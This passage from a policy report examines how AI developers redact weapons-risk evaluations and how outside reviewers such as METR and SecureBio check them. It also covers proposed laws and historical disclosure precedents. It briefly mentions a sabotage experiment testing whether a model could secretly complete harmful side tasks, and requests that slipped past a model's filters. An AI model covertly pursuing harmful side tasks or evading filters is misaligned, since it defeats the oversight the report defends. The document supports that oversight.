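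The most serious objection was that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk, although outsiders had tested it for other dangers. Anthropic writes that it ran most of its evaluations in-house and that input from external evaluators also contributes to its risk decisions. But the card has a section on external testing for autonomy and no such section for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may have had outside help in assessing weapons risk and not described it there.

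Anthropic said it held its conclusion "with some uncertainty", so the two sides disagree only slightly. MCNAIR could use the public card to identify the weakest parts of the argument, but couldn't find out whether a larger budget would have raised the score or whether more experts would have disagreed.

### Reviewers who can read the missing passages

METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, has used private material to review two parts of Anthropic's risk reporting, on sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Neither part covered weapons, but a weapons reviewer could follow the same procedure.

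For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report.

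Anthropic had justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. That error could matter under a law with fixed grounds for redaction, such as California's, because commercially sensitive information is not always a trade secret. METR thought the public safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. It accepted all five redactions overall but thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of them with little downside.

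The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, but some of the information that Anthropic left out of its report was more revealing. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published what it shared in correspondence, so a reviewer can approve every redaction without examining the most revealing omissions.

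METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found a simpler mistake. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none thought the model met the threshold. Five had initially answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from Anthropic's private messages that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 of 16.

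The survey's wording was a bigger problem than the miscount. The most skeptical answer was that the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold within three months. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and months of public use without trouble.

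METR listed the kinds of private evidence it had received and tried to mark the conclusions that depended on it. It also published separate reviews of the original report and of Anthropic's revised or planned version, so readers could see which objections disappeared because Anthropic had changed its text.

A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from both reviews, and METR could say if it did. In the sabotage review, METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic removed nothing from the automation review. But it could have vetoed either review entirely. METR could say throughout that a review was under way, so readers might have noticed if one had never appeared, but they wouldn't have known what it said.

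In April Anthropic promised to show some external reviewers the redacted text from another of its reports and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate.

### SecureBio's reviews of weapons risk

METR wrote that it lacked expertise in CBRN weapons and didn't review the weapons sections of Anthropic's February report. SecureBio has that expertise in biology and has done a pilot review of the weapons sections of a recent Anthropic Risk Report. MCNAIR recommends similar reviews for every major release. The assessor would see all the private data behind the company's decision, ask follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions about the risk.

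SecureBio also tests models before release and has published independent reports on some of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It requests versions without safeguards and says publicly if its access was inadequate. Developers can read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavorable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

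That last rule would be useful in any redacted assessment, because a trustworthy reviewer can say in one sentence, without revealing anything dangerous, whether a redacted paragraph contained a minor example or the main reason for concern.

SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private and reports only summary scores, so that developers can't train a model to pass particular tasks. If a model does much better on questions its developer might have seen than on the private ones, SecureBio has reason to distrust the higher score. Outsiders can't run this check on a test that the developer wrote and kept private.

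SecureBio created several of the virology and biology tests that developers use, so it isn't a fully independent judge of these assessments. It probably understands the test results better than anyone else. But if a developer's case depends heavily on those tests, someone else should judge whether they are good enough.

### How much access a reviewer needs

Even an unredacted report doesn't let outsiders test the model themselves. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for outside evaluators, covering both what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them.

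| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's tests | Information about safeguards | Suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers | Brief statements, such as whether results conflicted | Lists of safeguards and known vulnerabilities | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see some of its internal workings | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Filter settings and error rates | Large jumps in ability |
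| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal workings | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts | Direct access to the filters | Major leaps, or releases that depend on the results |

The best access level depends on which part of the developer's case is in doubt. Even AL1 can include a version of the model without safeguards, so an evaluator could check whether Heron scores 65%. AL2 is enough to check the sample size and the error rate. The evaluator would need the transcripts, which come with AL3, to find out whether the 30 requests that got past Heron's filters produced anything dangerous.

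Even the list of vulnerabilities at AL1 could help an attacker if it leaked, but Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can borrow protections from other industries. Evaluators can work through the developer's servers without receiving a copy of the model, use accounts that expire, and read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. The developer can screen evaluators beforehand and log every file they open. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and the risks manageable, though they don't give figures for how often evaluators leak.

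A supervised room is probably enough for an expert who needs a day or two to judge 30 answers, but it works less well for a reviewer who wants to run thousands of tests.

Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. In a week, testers can find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But a developer may keep changing the model during that time, so evaluators could end up testing a version noticeably different from the one released.

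### The Code's requirement and its exceptions

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to use outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, including CBRN. The evaluators must have adequate security and expertise in the risk, and must agree to protect confidential business information.

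The requirement has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if, for the risk in question, its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It may also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

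Developers could need the second exception often for weapons assessments, because qualified people are scarce. A developer could also use it after offering terms no serious evaluator would accept, such as three days of access and a company veto. The AI Office should be able to spot this, because a developer that used no outside evaluator has to explain why in its Model Report.

The public doesn't see that explanation. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it should tell the AI Office, in its Model Report on Mythos 5.1, either who independently tested the model for CBRN risk or which exception applied. MCNAIR's reviewers worked from the public system card and couldn't find this out. Publishing the evaluator's name or the exception would normally be harmless.

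### Reviewers who depend on the developer

A company that chooses its reviewer can pick a sympathetic one, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The financial part of this problem is easier to manage. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of its assessments and sometimes takes no money from them. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

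An outside assessor's dependence on companies for access is harder to manage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used AI. The companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, but they could remove or anonymize information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected which redactions it challenged.

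Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started. If companies with worrying results are more likely to leave, a report based on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is. METR could fix this by publishing the list of participants at the start of the assessment.

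METR's published criticism suggests that its dependence hasn't made its reviews useless. It called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate and listed many objections to the sabotage report. It accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, but so did MCNAIR on weapons, using only public evidence. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is too lenient.

The field is also small. McCaslin and colleagues include staff from METR and SecureBio, so some of the same organizations define good reporting, write the tests and review the results. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the reviews if more organizations could do this work, or if someone other than the developer chose the reviewer.

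### Secrecy that hides poor work

A developer can hide a badly designed test by claiming that its details are dangerous, but none of the errors described above depended on such a claim. OpenAI's easier virology test, Anthropic's miscounted survey and its flawed experiment on secret tasks all involved details that would not have helped anyone plan an attack. The companies had left those details out or mentioned them without explaining why they mattered, and people with more information or their own tests found the problems.

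Errors in the dangerous parts of a weapons evaluation would be harder to find, because few people could notice if a grader marked a wrong answer as correct, and publishing the answer for others to check might be irresponsible. Instead, a second expert can grade a random sample without seeing the first expert's marks. The developer can then publish how often the two agreed, which STREAM already calls for. If they agreed on 95 of 100 answers, readers would have reason to think the grading was consistent. Readers would still need to know how the developer chose the experts, because two people with the same training may make the same mistakes.

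### When employees talk to reviewers

Private reviews depend on employees answering questions frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

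The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

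Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company is entitled to punish an employee who leaks a filter's weak points, even to a trustworthy evaluator. But if employees don't know what they may share, the cautious ones will stop volunteering information, and a reviewer won't know which questions to ask. Companies and reviewers can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand who may talk to whom. For the two reviews of Anthropic's reports, a small METR team could question the company's staff in a shared Slack channel, where both sides could see the messages.

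## Who should decide what is withheld?

No single group is well placed to decide what a weapons risk report should leave out. Developers know the material best, but they gain from hiding bad results. Officials, outside experts and legislators have other weaknesses. In the most promising arrangement, the developer proposes each cut, and someone who has the full text can reject it. The main bill in Congress would do this for one kind of report, but not for the summaries in which weapons results usually appear.

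### What each decider knows and wants

A developer knows which dangerous questions its model answered correctly, which gaps in its safeguards are still open, and how much information a vague sentence leaves out. It also loses customers and reputation if the results look alarming, so it will tend to withhold too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a September 2026 essay that although his company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

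Developers can also publish too much. A company can't see its competitors' confidential findings, so it may not realize that a detail in its own report supplies what another report left out.

A regulator that receives full reports from every developer can notice this, and can ask intelligence agencies what attackers already know. But an official who releases a detail that later helps an attacker may lose their job, while hardly anyone will notice if a harmless score stays secret. Regulators will therefore also tend to withhold too much. And they may use secrecy to avoid explaining their own decisions. When the Trump administration's export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that officials had given no public explanation.

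Collecting the full reports in one place also creates a target. In January 2024 hackers broke into the online tool that chemical plants used to send security vulnerability assessments to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have had access to the assessments.

An independent body of experts can judge whether a passage would really help someone build a weapon, which most officials can't. Its judgment depends on its members, because scientists who value open publication may underrate a hazard and security specialists may overrate it. It can also review only what others send it. In AI, many qualified people have worked for a developer or need access to one, so the body might be too lenient with companies.

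Legislators write a fixed rule without knowing the particular findings it will cover, so nobody can bend it to hide one awkward result. A statute could, for example, require every developer to publish the number of questions in each weapons test and the specialists' score. But legislators often act soon after a scare, can't foresee every kind of document, and may take years to correct a mistake.

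### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Partly in response, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require US plants holding large amounts of listed chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan included a worst-case scenario estimating how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance. About 15,000 plants filed plans in the first round, due in June 1999.

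The EPA had intended to put the plans on the internet. The FBI and other agencies objected that terrorists could search a national database and rank the plants by how many people each could kill. In 1998 the EPA agreed to keep the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested the database under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and posted it themselves.

In August 1999 Congress blocked such requests for a year. It also told the president to have two studies done before writing permanent rules. The Justice Department studied how much online posting would increase the risk of terrorism, and the EPA studied how much public disclosure would encourage companies to make accidents less likely. Each found that the effect was real, so the rules had to give some weight to both.

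The rules, issued in August 2000, created at least 50 supervised reading rooms around the country. Visitors must show photo identification and sign in, and they may take notes but not make copies. Each person can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, regardless of location, as well as those for plants that threaten the area where they live or work. Officials who deliberately leak the scenarios can be fined, but a company may publish its own.

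The limit of ten was a clever way to separate honest readers from attackers. Someone worried about a nearby plant needed only one or two scenarios, but ranking all 15,000 plants would have taken one person 125 years. A group could have done it faster, though every member would have had to sign in.

Congress also made a mistake typical of fixed rules. Its definition of the restricted information left out the plans' executive summaries, where EPA rules required plants to describe their scenarios. Activists posted the summaries online. The EPA didn't drop the requirement until 2004.

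There seems to be little published evidence about how many people have used the reading rooms. Having to travel and show identification probably deterred many people. The public did learn some totals, including that 123 plants could each endanger more than a million people, which showed the scale of the problem without identifying a target.

The effects on safety are also hard to measure. In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, reported that 284 facilities had switched to safer chemicals or processes since 1999. Some may have done so because of disclosure, but others may have feared terrorism or wanted to save money. It is just as hard to show that the restrictions prevented an attack.

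Officials have since withheld more than Congress required. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA took the rest of the plans offline, although the 1999 law restricted only the scenarios. In 2024 it put much of that information back in an online tool. In March 2025 it announced that it would reconsider a 2024 rule that lets people within six miles of a plant ask the company for safety information, and in April it removed the online tool. The restrictions on the scenarios remain.

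A public reading room would be less useful for AI reports than for the plants' reports. Every plant had to report the same few numbers, which were most dangerous when compiled, so limiting how many plants each visitor could read about reduced the danger. A single passage in an AI report, such as one describing an open gap in a model's safeguards, can be dangerous by itself, and a visitor could memorize it. Also, no group has the special claim to the information that a plant's neighbors had, because a biological attack could affect people anywhere. A reading room could still work for an outline of a threat model or a set of redacted test questions.

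### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

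The board, a panel of outside experts that can only give advice, unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced the recommendation in December 2011. The journals agreed to wait, but the editor of *Science* said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. Some of those scientists wanted to watch for the same changes in wild viruses.

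Nobody managed to build such a scheme in time. It would have required deciding which laboratories, vaccine makers and health agencies qualified, in many countries, and then trusting all of them to keep the details secret. The law made this harder, because the government might have had to release its own copies of the papers under FOIA. Restricting the papers could also have meant that researchers needed licenses to share them abroad, since US export rules exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish openly. The Dutch government separately insisted that Fouchier get an export license before sending his revised paper to *Science*.

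In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they doubted that anyone could set up a sharing scheme quickly. The advisory board met again in March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

The board gave several reasons. The revised papers explained the results more clearly, including that the virus hadn't killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members had heard new evidence that the findings could help with surveillance, and most concluded that the details wouldn't immediately enable misuse. The government had also just adopted a policy for screening risky research earlier. Without a sharing scheme, the board could no longer recommend a middle course. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained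 in a letter, later leaked, that the organizers had designed the meeting to produce its outcome. The papers appeared in May and June.

The reversal suggests that expert reviewers should be able to question the authors before deciding, and that someone should build the channel for sharing details before anyone makes a dangerous finding. It doesn't show that the first recommendation was foolish, since the board had judged unclear drafts and its preferred solution depended on a scheme that didn't exist. Fouchier's paper appeared six months after that recommendation became public, which is long enough for an AI developer to replace a model.

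AI reports should be easier to share selectively than the H5N1 methods, which scientists around the world wanted for their own research. The main people who need a full weapons evaluation are a few officials and evaluators who want to check its conclusion. Fouchier and Kawaoka also wanted to publish, and the board held them back, whereas a developer with a bad result would often rather stay silent. A board reviewing AI reports would therefore frequently have to argue for more disclosure, and advice alone would probably achieve little with a company that prefers secrecy.

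### The main bill in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would give all four deciders a role. Congress would set the permitted grounds for redaction. The developer would redact its own documents, licensed outside experts would examine the largest companies, and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the unredacted versions of the developer's redacted documents. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

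For frameworks and transparency reports, the bill mostly follows California's redaction rule, but it would also let developers redact text to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which would clearly include filters and other safeguards against weapons misuse. It also drops the word "necessary", so a developer could more easily defend cutting a whole paragraph to protect one detail. However, the developer would always have to explain a redaction, even if the explanation was itself sensitive, and would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

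That copy would be a major improvement on the state laws, which give officials no automatic access to redacted text. But the duty applies only when a developer redacts something. As in the states, a company that published a short summary instead might avoid the duty. The bill requires information about each risk assessment and its results but doesn't specify how much, and one clause calls this information "summaries".

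The bill is stricter for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess how well the company manages catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the organization would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the report before officials saw it.

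The company would then publish the verification report, making cuts only where "reasonably necessary". It could move sensitive material to a confidential annex, but it would have to describe what it had left out and why. That requirement would close the summary loophole for this report. If the organization had found that a model gave correct answers to weapons questions, the company could withhold the answers but would have to disclose that it had withheld material of that kind.

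The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could also request a review of a redaction they considered too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The bill doesn't specify what happens after the decision, but a company that refused to restore the passage would risk a lawsuit, with penalties of up to $1 million a day and a possible court order. Researchers and journalists couldn't request a review, although an attorney general could take up their complaint.

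| Document | Who could see the full text | Who could overrule a cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework or transparency report | Under Secretary | A court, if an attorney general sued |
| Verification report on a very large developer | Under Secretary, and the US Attorney General on request | Under Secretary, after a 30-day review |

The bill would not require companies to get officials' approval for redactions before publication. Prior approval would catch bad redactions sooner, but it would delay either the report or the model's release, and officials afraid of a leak might approve every cut. A later review avoids the delay and still gives companies a reason to be careful. But readers might rely on a misleading report for a month or more.

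### Leaks and concealment under the bill

People who fear leaks can point to gaps in the bill. It exempts verification reports held by the Under Secretary from FOIA, but not the unredacted frameworks and transparency reports. FOIA has no general exemption for public safety, so to withhold a dangerous passage, officials would probably have to argue that it was confidential commercial information. The bill also limits staff access to those with a "specific need to know", but that rule doesn't clearly cover these unredacted documents either.

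The verification reports could also spread widely, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. One clause seems to entitle the attorneys general to the full versions, but another refers to redacted copies. If all 50 states got the full versions, a thief could target 50 more places, and each state's own records law would apply to its copy.

Under a separate provision, large developers would undergo an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. To protect public safety, developers could forbid those auditors to take notes or require them to read documents on the company's premises. The rule for verification organizations oddly omits public safety and mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information, even though these organizations' experts might see more dangerous material. Congress could easily copy the broader wording into that rule.

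People who fear concealment have good reason to object to the annual audit rules. The bill gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted audit report. Another clause seems to entitle the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything published with redactions, which would include the audit. Congress should resolve the contradiction in favor of the full copy, because officials can't judge a redaction without seeing the text it removes.

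Another problem is that the bill's text differs from its sponsors' description. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill as requiring large developers to report catastrophic risk from their models to the Under Secretary, including risk from internal use. The text creates a confidential channel for such reports, but the only ones it clearly requires are regular summaries of risk from internal use. Officials might therefore not receive a confidential report of an alarming weapons test on a model intended for release.

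The review process would also depend heavily on one new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the Under Secretary's position. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar concern about another proposed federal framework, in which a government evaluation before release would be binding only as far as the agency had the staff and tools. The institute also suggested that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. With government assessors, fewer outsiders would hold weapons findings, but the assessors would be more exposed to political pressure.

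The bill would replace state rules on these subjects, so California and New York couldn't make up for a weak Under Secretary. State attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal rules, but their states couldn't require more disclosure.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator and require outside evaluators to grade the most powerful models every 180 days. Companies would also publish safety plans. Public debate about the draft has focused on evaluators, blocking dangerous models and overriding state laws, rather than on redactions.

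The choice of evaluators would still affect what the public learned about weapons findings. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without a license or government standards. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator competing on those terms would have little reason to contest a redaction.

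Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator missed a dangerous weapons result, the Commerce Department might never learn enough to ask for it.

The department would also need to use sensitive findings in court. It could block a model only by showing a federal judge a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale the state laws call catastrophic, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). In a weapons case, the best evidence might be the model's correct answers, which the judge would have to read under seal. The public might then see a decision without its main reasons. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the Secretary of Commerce could act first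 and would have to publish any final order and explain each redaction.

Anthropic's defenders worry about too much government power. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He also said the company would revise the draft bill's language on state laws to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

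Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for developers to publish regular risk reports and to hire at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of them. It also called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. The leaked draft's self-certification rule is hard to reconcile with these proposals.

### Evaluators inside companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes another way to reduce the developer's advantage in information. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation.

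Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work under terms by which evaluators would see safety information that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish, and would publish their own evidence and conclusions. It also announced that the company was working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Embedding a biologist at the company could reduce the danger of weapons findings leaking, because the biologist could read the most dangerous material there without taking a copy. The biologist could also question the people who ran the test, and would see results that the company had never put in any report, which a review of redactions cannot uncover.

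However, the public learns only what the company lets the evaluator publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that it could help other AI developers move faster, not that it could help someone build a weapon. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

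Readers of that assessment know much more about what is missing than readers of an ordinary summary. They still have to rely on METR's account of most of the important evidence, and METR had to accept Anthropic's decision about what to remove. Congress could instead let embedded evaluators ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, as the *FRONTIER Act* would let attorneys general do for verification reports. Evaluators would have read the missing passage, so they could identify an unjustified redaction that an outsider could only suspect.
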